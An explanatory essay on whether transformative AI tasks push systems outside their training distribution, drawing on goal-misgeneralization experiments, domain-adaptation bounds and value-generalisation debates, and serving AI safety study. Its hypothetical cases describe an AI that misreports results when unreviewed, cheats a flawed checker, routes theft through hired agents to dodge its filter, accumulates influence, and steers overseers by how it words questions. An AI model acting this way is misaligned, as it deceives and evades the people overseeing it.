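# Whether transformative AI tasks necessarily carry the world beyond the training distribution

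## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI system gets its values from training, which covers only part of the world. One argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is that any system useful enough to transform science, the economy or security would have to work in situations unlike those in its training, so nobody could have checked its values where they matter most.

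As a test case, suppose a health agency puts an AI system in charge of a cancer research programme. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) offers a usable definition of success: a treatment that removes all the cancer cells from a patient's body and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. This definition describes an outcome, but nobody can write down the steps that lead to it, so the system would have to pick hypotheses, commission experiments, learn techniques that don't exist yet and decide which patients go into which trial. If it made progress, it would also change the conditions it works in. Hospitals would reorganise around the new treatments, and regulators might start to rely on the system's judgement because few people could still follow the biology. The remaining tumours would be the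 ones that earlier treatments failed to kill.

The agency's system remains hypothetical, but today's systems do parts of what it would do. *Cancer Grand Challenges awards $10M to research team aiming to develop AI "co-scientists"* (The Cancer Letter, November 2026) reports on funding for AI agents that would help researchers analyse data, generate hypotheses and suggest experiments. A Stanford group has gone further and organised 37,000 agents into a "virtual biotech". According to BusinessToday's *AI biotech without humans?*, the agents catalogued roughly 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week and proposed a drug against a protein associated with lung cancer, though the researchers stress that the findings still need to be tested in laboratory experiments and human trials. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that the full loop from hypothesis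 to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal, and in the kind of research she proposes, scientists still choose the experiments.

The argument about such a system has four steps:

1. A transformative task either changes the world greatly or demands work unlike any done before.
2. Doing the task therefore puts the system in situations unlike those it met in training.
3. Training fixes a system's values only for situations like the ones in training.
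4. So the system's values are untested where the stakes are highest.

Gillen and Barnett defend something close to all four, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, makes a version of the argument that focuses on security tasks.

Step 4 is a fairly modest conclusion, because untested values may turn out fine. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that went on to follow them in French. An argument for catastrophe needs more premises. Bensinger lists his in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for an explicit argument. He holds that systems able to do science at a human level will want to kill all humans if they can, unless they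 value human survival; that by default they won't value it; that developers will scale early systems up until they are able to kill everyone; and that no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination will come in time. Ngo and colleagues need similar premises: many goals make power useful, training would reinforce goals that motivate seeking power, and misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power. A reader can reject all of these premises and still accept steps 1 to 4.

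### What the terms mean

Developers train the systems at issue by running a model, scoring its outputs and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training distribution is the range of situations the model encountered during training and how often each occurred. Frequency matters because a situation that occurred twice in a billion examples may have barely affected the model.

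A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The cancer system faces a shift if it learned from trials on patients who had never taken its drugs and now runs trials on patients who have. A situation is out of distribution if it was absent from training or very rare in it. Both are matters of degree, and both can be measured formally.

Learned values are the dispositions, formed by training, that determine which outcomes and actions a system favours. The term does not imply that the system has feelings. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the model does well at that goal there without further tuning, whether or not it represents the goal internally or "desires" it. The same behaviour can therefore be consistent with several goals at once.

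Step 3 rests on that consequence, which Shah and colleagues state in general terms. Training selects a setting of the model's parameters by its score on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on that data but lead to different behaviour in later situations. Because the training score can't separate them, which one the developers get depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. In the cancer programme, the model might favour helping patients under θ₁ and producing results that reviewers accept under θ₂. The two settings look the same as long as reviewers can check everything.

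The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder then named Open Philanthropy. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant something larger than policy changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. His colleague Muehlhauser later reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

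Karnofsky's more detailed version counts an AI development as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- systems that could do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment, or over half of its wages, in 2016;
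- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI that itself drives the transition.

These are mostly tests of ability and effect. Karnofsky says that systems able to do research unaided might still work alongside human scientists, and might go faster that way. So his definition doesn't settle whether anyone would hand over the whole cancer programme. It also doesn't require the work to be new, which matters for how strongly "necessarily" can be read.

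### The coin at the end of the level

People have publicly discussed the worry in step 3 since at least 2016, years before there was any experimental evidence for it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first demonstration in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards.

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, an arcade-like game from a suite that other researchers had built to test whether agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In the training version, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and became good at the game.

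Then they moved the coin to a random reachable spot, and the agent generally ran straight past it to the end of the level. It could still jump and dodge as well as before, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

The agent had two parts, a policy that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. To test whether the agent had learned to seek the end wall, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that it could pass through. The critic still gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, which should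 discourage anyone hoping to identify a single goal in a trained system, even a toy one.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what training was meant to teach. They contrast it with capability failure, where the system fails to act competently. Their formal definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents pursuing various possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over "devices", fixed rules that turn observations into moves with no goal behind them. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is larger on average than p_dev(τ). In a grid small enough for exact calculation, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path heading for the goal's old location came from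 a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random before finding a memorised route. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for anything large.

The distinction matters to the argument because people would notice if a system meant to cure cancer failed in unfamiliar territory and cured nothing, whereas the worry is about systems that succeed at the hard parts. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined system that plans using two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions make the system more competent, but if the scores are skewed, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result.

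The CoinRun failure was less bad than "ignores the coin" suggests, because the levels funnel the agent along a path where it often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The failure was also easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin on the test levels, and larger shares helped more. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, and it suggests that a little variety can help a lot. But the original 100,000 levels already differed in layout and obstacles, and those differences did nothing to teach the agent whether the goal was to reach the coin or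 to move right. The experimenters knew which feature to vary because they had designed the test around it. In the cancer programme, nobody has a list of the features that happened to stay fixed in training.

Very broad training might break up most such coincidences without anyone having to list them. Ngo and colleagues accept that a wider range of tasks would remove many of them, but expect some to survive because some substitutes are useful in nearly every task. So many real tasks require resources that training could keep rewarding the acquisition of resources for its own sake. The 2023 replication suggests another remedy. A second agent kept learning in the levels with the moved coin, without any information about reward there, and generalized correctly. It even went back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. But the second agent had access to the new situations, and for a transformative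 task the disagreement is over whether anyone can supply them before they have real consequences.

Langosco and colleagues also give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some substitute goal must correlate with the intended one during training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak and think most real problems meet them. They add that meeting both doesn't guarantee failure, since a system may still learn the intended goal. So CoinRun supports step 3 as a claim about what training leaves possible, but it doesn't show how often a modern system, trained on far more than one game, would go wrong.

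### Three meanings of "necessarily"

Step 2 is where the word "necessarily" comes in, and people who use it can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the task involves new situations by definition. Gillen and Barnett call a task novel if it requires an AI to do things that its initial training didn't teach, and they count large-scale science as novel in this sense. If that is right, step 2 follows for science with little further argument. But then someone has to show that curing cancer is novel in this sense, and some of the work may be familiar work in enormous quantity, as the cataloguing of 50,000 trials was. Karnofsky's criterion about jobs raises the same difficulty for the economy, because the jobs already exist and any novelty has to come from what happens to the world once machines do them. Even where the novelty is real, the situation has to be new in some respect that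 separates one set of values from another, and a situation that is new only because it involves an unknown protein might not be.

"Necessarily" may instead mean that nobody could engineer a system for the task in any other way. Gillen and Barnett argue that developers could try to work out a response to every obstacle in advance, but there are too many obstacles, and a whole class of them may come as a surprise. A system that works out responses as it goes takes less effort to build and copes better. It also has to learn along the way, as the physicists of the Manhattan Project did when they invented Monte Carlo methods, which calculate with random samples, because they needed them. Gillen and Barnett say people could decide what the system learns only if they understood both the problem and the gaps in the system's abilities, and then research would go little faster than it does now. If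 people just approve whatever the system asks to learn, they add only some protection against obviously harmful lessons. This is a serious argument, but it establishes a trade-off between speed and safety, so "necessarily" here means something like "at the speed people want". Gillen and Barnett accept that a human in the loop is fine for some tasks, and they say that many of their claims are about what is unlikely with current methods, as opposed to impossible in principle.

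The remaining possibility is that safer ways exist but competition rules them out. A cautious agency could let its cancer system propose one experiment at a time and wait for a committee to approve each one. A rival that skipped the committee would get results sooner. Gillen and Barnett note that many well-resourced companies and governments want powerful AI, so any safety plan has to work despite the least careful of them. Bensinger similarly argues that if some early developers can build dangerously capable systems, many others will soon be able to, and some of them will go ahead. His evidence is how quickly other groups matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This is decent evidence about how fast the technology spreads, but weaker evidence about what governments would allow once the danger was plain. Bensinger makes an exception for a heavily enforced global ban. On this reading, step 2 is a forecast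 about companies and states, and an effective law or treaty could make it false without any change in the technology.

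## What counts as leaving the training distribution

An obvious objection to step 2 of the argument is that it is trivially true. No two patients are alike, this year's tumours differ from last year's, and almost every message a chatbot receives differs from every message in its training data. If these differences count as leaving the training distribution, every AI system in use has already left it, and the phrase doesn't distinguish the cancer programme from any other system.

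### Almost everything lies outside the hull

The objection also has a mathematical version that is harder to dismiss. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) treats each training example as a point whose coordinates are its measurements, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The convex hull of the training set contains every point that is a weighted average of training examples. If the only measurement is a patient's age, the hull is the range from the youngest patient to the oldest. With two measurements, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A system interpolates when a new example falls inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates when it falls outside. Many researchers thought that neural networks work well because they interpolate, and expected performance to drop outside the hull.

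When each example has many measurements, though, hardly any new points fall inside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull goes to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training examples, and to 0 if there are fewer. At d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and each photograph in the standard ImageNet collection has 150,528 measurements.

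Real photographs aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked two collections of photographs, including ImageNet, and a set of handwritten digits. As they kept more of each image, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially, becoming negligible long before they reached the full image. Using a neural network's internal representation instead of the pixels made little difference. When they kept 10 of the 512 numbers with which a pretrained network represents an ImageNet picture, 90% of the test pictures were inside the hull, but only 1% were when they kept 30.

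The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so none of this required a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) argues more generally that with high-dimensional data like this, a system has to extrapolate even when the training and test examples come from one distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. Yet image classifiers do very well on such pictures, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a system will perform on new examples.

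The hull definition is also useless for the argument about transformative AI. If "unlike those in training" means "outside the hull", step 2 is true of every transformative task, but also of sorting holiday photos. Step 3 then loses its support, since systems already behave well outside the hull every day. Defining the term by results would be no better. If a situation counts as out of distribution whenever a system does something terrible in it, then every catastrophe involves leaving the distribution, simply because no catastrophe happened in training.

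It makes more sense to ask how far a situation is from the training distribution than whether it is inside or outside it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited", and *Broadening the training set for alignment* criticizes the usual division into in and out of distribution as too broad. But differences between pixels are the wrong measure of distance for a question about behaviour.

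### Measuring a shift by the errors it allows

A simple alternative is to compare frequencies. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs in training and q(x) how often it occurs in use. Suppose no situation is more than M times as common in use as in training, so that q(x) ≤ M·p(x) for every x. If ℓ(x) is the system's average loss in situation x, and losses are never negative, then:

Σ q(x)·ℓ(x) ≤ M · Σ p(x)·ℓ(x)

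The left side is the expected loss in use, and the right side is M times the expected loss in training. So if the cancer system fails in one training episode per million and M is 1,000, it can fail in up to one episode per thousand in use.

The worst case occurs when all the failures come from the situations whose frequency grows by the largest factor. Suppose the system misreports its results when, and only when, no reviewer will read the raw data, and that this happened in one training episode per million. If reviewers get busier and the frequency rises to one episode per thousand, the failure rate rises a thousandfold although the system hasn't changed. At a million episodes a day, that means a thousand false reports. If a situation was absent from training, p(x) is zero, so no finite M works and there is no bound. The system may still do well there, but its training record doesn't guarantee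 it.

The bound assumes that the system behaves in each situation as it did in training, which rules out a system that keeps learning after deployment. It also assumes that somebody has decided which situations count as the same. A description that includes every molecule makes every situation new and M infinite, which brings back the original objection. A description as broad as "a patient with cancer" makes every situation familiar and M equal to 1, but the failure rate within that category can then change without anyone noticing. A useful description groups cases that the system handles alike, and finding it takes some knowledge of what the system responds to.

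Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow for a further problem, that the right answers may change too. Their setting is a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, such as a spam filter trained on one group's mail and then used for somebody else's. Leaving aside a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow, their bound for a rule h is:

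ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the rule's error rate in the target domain T, where people use it, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source domain S, where it was trained.

The middle term measures how much the domains differ in ways that affect the kind of rule being trained. Any two rules that the training method could have produced disagree at some rate in each domain, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of rules. Differences between the domains that don't change how often any two rules disagree therefore add nothing to the bound. This measure improves on a simpler one that counts every difference between the domains, which Ben-David and colleagues also consider but find too strict.

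The two settings of the cancer system, θ₁ (helping patients) and θ₂ (results that reviewers accept), show why this term matters for values. We can treat each as a rule that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable. If the two rules give the same answer for every action in training but differ on about 30% of the actions in use, then half of d is at least 0.3, and the bound allows an error rate of 30% or more, even for a system that made no errors in training. "Get the coin" and "go right" were a pair of this kind in CoinRun.

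The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single available rule can achieve across the two domains. It is large when no such rule fits both. Suppose the cancer system receives only a trial report and a reviewer's signature. During training, a signature means that somebody understood and checked the data. Years later, the same signature on the same report may mean only that the reviewer trusts the system. If the right response to the report is now different, no rule based on the report and signature can be right in both periods. More training on the earlier period won't help, because the system needs information that it isn't getting.

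The bound is weak as a practical tool for advanced AI. Large neural networks are so flexible that some pair of rules will disagree almost anywhere, which pushes d towards its maximum of 2, where the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The bound also counts trivial and fatal mistakes equally. To estimate d, developers need examples from the target domain, though not the right answers for them. A spam filter's developers can sample a new user's inbox before the filter sorts it, but the cancer system's developers can't sample hospitals as they will be after the system transforms them. The bound is still useful because it separates failures where training never decided between two rules from failures where no rule the system could have learned would work in both domains.

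### Shifts that change verdicts

A shift is value-relevant if it brings up situations where two sets of values disagree, even though training could have produced either set and the two agreed throughout training.

A very large change can fail this test. Suppose the cancer programme moves from lung tumours to childhood leukaemia, in a country whose medical records are in a language that was rare in the training data and whose laboratories use machines released last year. Almost every input is different, but if reviewers there can still count the cancer cells in a blood sample, a system that favours helping patients would recommend the same treatments as one that favours results reviewers accept. Both systems might do the job badly because the work is unfamiliar, but the difference in their values wouldn't affect their recommendations.

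Now suppose the only change is that one compound is added to a list of thousands. PET scans find many tumours by how much glucose they take up. This compound stops tumours from taking up glucose without killing them, so they vanish from the scans. A system that favours helping patients would withdraw the compound, while one that favours results reviewers accept would submit it for approval. Adding the compound barely changes the inputs, far less than the move to leukaemia does.

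The definition's weakness is that someone has to know which rival values training left open. With PET scans, a biologist might guess, and could then build a test case with a false disappearance in it. Other rivals may not occur to anyone until they lead to different actions. So the definition doesn't give developers an automatic way to detect when a system has left the training distribution. But it does make step 2 specific: step 2 has to claim that transformative tasks bring up situations where those values favor different actions.

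A situation also has to include what the system can do and what it knows. If the system becomes able to alter the medical records, it has an option it never had in training, even if the hospital ward itself hasn't changed.

### When people have no verdict either

Each of these examples has a right answer that a system might miss. In some new situations, people haven't settled on an answer.

A system can leave its training distribution when its model of the world, or ontology, changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a particular temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics. Atoms aren't clearly defined objects in the new model, and may not appear in it at all, so the agent can't tell which states of the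 world satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

De Blanc tries out a solution on a small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program looks for a map φ from the new positions to the old ones, and another map going back, that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. To score how good a new position is, the agent can then translate it with φ and apply its old utility function U.

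In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the old model to the ends of the new one and split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The translated goal was worth 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. But this goal was easy to translate because it was at an end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old positions, the same map would have given the fourth of the five new positions a value of 1 and the middle position about 0.5. That 0.5 comes entirely from the structure of the two models, not from anyone's judgment that the middle is half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models.

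He also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which don't change when its theories do. He finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy for it. A cancer system whose goal was clear scans would never need to redefine that goal when its theory of tumours changed, but it would keep recommending the compound that hides tumours from the scanner.

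Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term model splintering for the move to a new model of the world in which the old goals may no longer be well defined. The cancer programme could face this problem without any change in fundamental physics. Gillen and Barnett's definition of success requires removing all the cancer cells. Suppose the system's research replaces the categories "cancerous" and "healthy" with a risk score for every cell, and most healthy adults have many cells with middling scores. "All the cancer cells" could then mean several different things, and treating patients according to some of those meanings would do great harm. The patients are the same as before, so comparing how often each kind of patient appears in training and in use would show no shift.

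Concepts often survive a change of theory. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong gives the example of energy, which changed somewhat with relativity but is clearly continuous with the earlier concept. Physicists can also abandon a concept that no longer helps, as they did with the ether. A system instructed to prevent suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering, however badly it fits the system's new model.

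Armstrong's *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) argues that nobody can write down what "human" or "suffering" means across all possible futures. He still thinks "prevent human suffering" is a meaningful instruction, because people know what it means in typical cases and have some sense of how to extend it to others, such as imperfect software copies of human minds. He calls the ability to make such extensions well "value generalisation". He thinks AI urgently needs this ability because an AI that optimises hard will look for unusual cases, where it can score highly on a goal without achieving what people wanted.

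He also argues that most standard failures in AI alignment are failures of value generalisation, including systems that tamper with their own reward signal and classifiers fooled by inputs an opponent designed. A category this broad has the same defect as the claim that everything shifts. Developers also need to know which new cases are worth worrying about.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, is more selective. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he says that extending concepts to unfamiliar cases is a large part of what philosophers do. They start with confident judgements about ordinary cases, which serve as training data, then propose a principle and test it on strange cases. If the principle and the judgements clash, they revise one or the other. He asks, for instance, whether it's morally acceptable to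 use pigs in medical experiments, a question the cancer programme would face early on. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing morality to that case, but people may still care a great deal how an AI does this, because they want it done their way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is.

For this reason Carlsmith wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of it eventually, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. An AI could know how people would extend the concept of honesty and still extend it differently. Some differences might be harmless. He imagines an AI that has a slightly alien concept, "schmonesty", but still acts honestly enough in the cases that matter.

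He also thinks it's easy to overstate the problem. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone, or lying about one's motives, is unacceptable. People often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe. Hard cases can also matter less because they are hard. If you value life and come across a self-replicating computer pattern, the features that make you doubt it is alive may also give you less reason to care about it. He is less worried than Armstrong about extreme optimisation, because a concept only needs to withstand the pressure that a particular AI will actually put on it. An AI that uses honesty as a limit on its conduct puts less pressure on the concept than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

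The exception Carlsmith discusses at length is manipulation. People already disagree about whether emotional rhetoric manipulates an audience. A very capable AI would be much better at predicting and steering human reactions than any parent, teacher or advertiser, so it would constantly face choices without precedent in human practice. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of humans by AIs could amount to an existential catastrophe. He suggests starting with AIs that don't need such a human-like grasp of values and using them to help solve the finer problems, but these AIs would probably be able to manipulate the people they work with, so the problem of manipulation is hard to postpone.

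One critic of the essay doubts that "human-like" is a safe target, since humans disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong. The objection has force, and Carlsmith accepts part of it when he says that different people might extend their values in different ways. But it weakens his claim about manipulation less, because people who disagree about ethics in general can still agree that they don't want an AI to manipulate them.

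### Asking and abstaining

A natural reply is that an AI doesn't have to guess when it recognises that a case is unfamiliar, because it can ask somebody or do nothing. Carlsmith agrees that asking will often work, and methods exist for detecting novelty and calling for help. For the glucose compound, one good question to an oncologist would probably be enough.

But asking can fail, and Carlsmith describes three ways this can happen. The case may be too complicated for a human to understand, or the answer may come too late. The AI may also be able to predict that one wording will get a yes and another a no, so that by choosing the wording it also chooses the answer. If the question is about manipulation, the AI has to answer part of it before it can ask.

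Armstrong finds the same difficulty in the phrase "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human". Informing someone means choosing which details to include, such as whether to mention possible suffering in insects, and that choice gets harder as situations become less normal. Pressure isn't always wrong either. If a child is about to die and there's no time to explain, people would want the AI to tell them that, as long as it hadn't let the emergency develop in order to get its way. Armstrong says that some ways of getting feedback are clearly better than others. But a system has to extend some human values correctly just to ask a fair question.

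The number of questions matters too. Suppose the cancer system makes a million decisions a day and asks about one in a thousand. At ten minutes per answer, that takes about 21 people working eight-hour days, which any large agency could afford. If the system asks about one decision in ten, it takes more than 2,000 people. A system that asked about every input outside the convex hull would ask about practically everything, so it has to limit its questions to cases where values might diverge.

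Abstaining avoids the problem of wording, but it also has consequences. In the cancer programme, it usually means that patients stay on the old treatment, and some will die of cancers that the new one might have cured. An agency could reasonably accept that harm in the few cases where a mistake would be irreversible. It would be much harder to accept if most of the useful work was unfamiliar, because the system would then abstain most of the time.

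## Scientific tasks: new knowledge and new plans

The more often scientific work raises questions that a cautious system's training left open, the more often the system would have to abstain. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett expect such questions throughout any project on the scale of curing cancer. They start from the task, work out what kind of system could do it, and then consider how far training could have determined that system's goals.

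### From a hard task to an untried plan

Gillen and Barnett call a task hard when only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions would succeed, people can specify it only by its outcome, and the obstacles are new and varied. Following a recipe isn't hard in this sense, because the recipe lists the steps. The Apollo Program was hard in this sense, and by their account so was proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Much of the work in such projects has to happen in order, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

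They argue that a system able to do this must be roughly consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their results. In simplified notation, let a be the system's early actions, s the later state of the world, and G the event that the system achieves its goal. The goal is consequentialist if:

P(G | s, a) = P(G | s)

Success at some goals depends only on the outcome, not on how the system reached it. "No cancer cells remain and the patient is otherwise unharmed" is one such goal. "Never lie to a patient" is a constraint on how the system acts, and two ways of reaching the same cure can differ in whether they satisfy it. Gillen and Barnett accept that a capable system may also have constraints and needn't pursue outcomes perfectly. But they think the outcome goal mainly determines what the system does when something unforeseen happens, because a system that can recognise success can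 still compare responses that nobody prepared it for.

The system also has to learn, and some of what it needs to learn is facts. Gillen and Barnett give the example of Hodgkin and Huxley, who discovered how nerve cells fire. Most nerve cells are too small for an electrode, but some squids have extremely large axons, the long fibres that carry a nerve cell's signal. Researchers could put electrodes inside these axons and measure the voltage across the membrane, and those experiments led to the discovery that moving ions produce the signal. Nobody could have planned the experiments without first knowing about the squid's axons.

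Scientific tasks also require skills, some of which, like the Manhattan Project's Monte Carlo methods, have to be invented. Skills also build on each other. Newton and Leibniz connected integration with differentiation in the 17th century, but Riemann could not define integration rigorously until the 19th, after mathematicians had worked out the theory of limits.

A system that has made a scientific discovery can consider plans that weren't available to it before. These plans may resemble neither the ones that training rewarded nor the ones it punished. The system still has to rank them, so it extrapolates. This part of the argument is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition of a discovery.

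The historical examples don't show a value-relevant shift, though. A researcher who wanted to understand nerves and one who only wanted to impress a committee would both have welcomed the giant axon. The same goes for Monte Carlo methods. New knowledge led to new plans in both cases, but the plans gave people with different values no reason to disagree. To show such a shift, Gillen and Barnett need to explain how learning could cause values that agreed throughout training to diverge.

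### How learning can expose a flaw

Their account is about systems that behave well in training for a bad reason, then lose that reason when they learn something or gain an option.

Suppose a system learns to solve puzzles while a flawed program checks its solutions. The overseers catch the system exploiting the flaw and punish it. They hope that it now disfavours cheating, but it may instead have acquired a false belief that cheating doesn't work. ("Belief" here means information that guides the system's choices, however a network stores it.) Suppose also that the system cheats whenever p·g > c, where p is its estimate of the chance that cheating would work, g is how much it values a passing result, and c is how strongly it disfavours cheating. If g is 10, a system with p = 0.9 and c = 20 doesn't cheat, because 9 is less than 20. Neither does a system with p = 0.01 and c = 1, because 0.1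 is less than 1. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them in training. If the second system later finds out that the chance is really 0.9, it starts to cheat, although its values haven't changed.

This is an awkward problem for science, where the system's purpose is to correct false beliefs. But a system that is good at correcting its beliefs would also do so during training. It would probably find out that the checker was exploitable while developers could still punish it for acting on the discovery. The false beliefs most likely to survive are about things it could not investigate during training, such as what happens when nobody reads the raw data.

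A constraint can also be separate from the main goal. Gillen and Barnett compare this to a fear of heights, which people will try to overcome if it gets in the way of something they want. They imagine an AI that is supposed to make money legally and ethically, but is caught stealing from bank accounts and punished. It might then learn to want money made honestly, or it might go on wanting money and add a filter that rejects actions resembling theft. Both versions behave alike in training, but the one with the filter might later hire people or other AI systems to do the illegal part, because hiring them doesn't trigger the filter.

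More thinking can have the same effect as more knowledge. One example is a chess program that searches through possible moves using a learned rule of thumb. Suppose its trainers wanted it to win while keeping its bishops far apart, and the rule of thumb came to include this preference. The program keeps its bishops apart when its search is short, but with a longer search it finds winning lines that override the rule, and it puts the bishops wherever they're useful.

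In the remaining case, something that was useful for reaching the goal becomes a goal itself. An AI trained to run a factory does better if it has influence over the employees, so training may leave it valuing influence a little for its own sake. Suppose it gives a unit of factory output a weight of 0.99 and a unit of influence a weight of 0.01. While its options involve only a few units of each, its choices depend almost entirely on output. But if it can gain 1,000 units of influence by giving up one unit of output, it will, because it values that influence at 10 and the lost output at 0.99. The cancer system could come to value laboratory capacity in the same way, and nobody would notice until it had a real chance to gain much more capacity.

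Gillen and Barnett stress that any one of these failures is enough to leave the system pursuing the wrong goal. That's true, but the overall risk depends on how likely each one is. They also discuss a fourth possibility, that the goal drifts when the system mistakes something it comes across for a new instruction. If each of the four had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 34%. At 1% each, it would be about 4%. They don't estimate these rates, and nothing in the argument so far rules out the low ones. They concede that a system whose goals drifted like this would most likely break and stop being capable of the task. They also think it plausible that their work contains mistakes that would dramatically change the conclusions.

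### Small tasks in large projects

All of this assumes that a single system carries out a project from beginning to end. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022), an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry about AI, doubts that early transformative systems will work this way. He expects developers to train them on smaller tasks with shorter feedback loops and to combine the resulting abilities in large collaborative projects, which would involve many humans at first and gradually become more automated. He also expects AI to be able to generate ideas, spot problems with them and suggest changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks many kinds of limited systems could plausibly speed up research a great deal.

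Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, but there is a practical reason to expect him to be right about this one. Training by trial and error requires many scored attempts. A three-year research programme produces one score every three years, while a task such as predicting the result of an overnight assay can produce thousands in a week. Developers will therefore have to train on small tasks.

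Gillen and Barnett could agree with this. If developers train only on the parts of a task, the whole task is absent from training, which is roughly what they claimed. The disagreement is about whether combining the parts leads to situations where values diverge.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the most detailed case that transformative AI tasks need not carry the world beyond the training distribution. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Its model case is a translation system, which could draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry but would still only turn one text into another and stop. Such a system could work without a formal definition of good translation.

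Drexler applies the idea to cancer. An earlier paper on AI values had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that nobody would assign all biomedical research to one system as a single task. Separate systems would develop techniques, run experiments, model cells and compare proposals. People would keep control of funding, experiments on living subjects and treatment, partly because law and institutional rules already require it. He expects people to keep making the strategic decisions too, because such decisions seldom have to be made in seconds, and a system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options.

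He also sketches how such a design service might work. One component turns a conversation into a rough concept, another turns the concept into a technical specification, and a third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. No component's task is to steer the world's future. Anything a component did beyond its task would waste resources, so developers who select for efficiency would tend to eliminate it.

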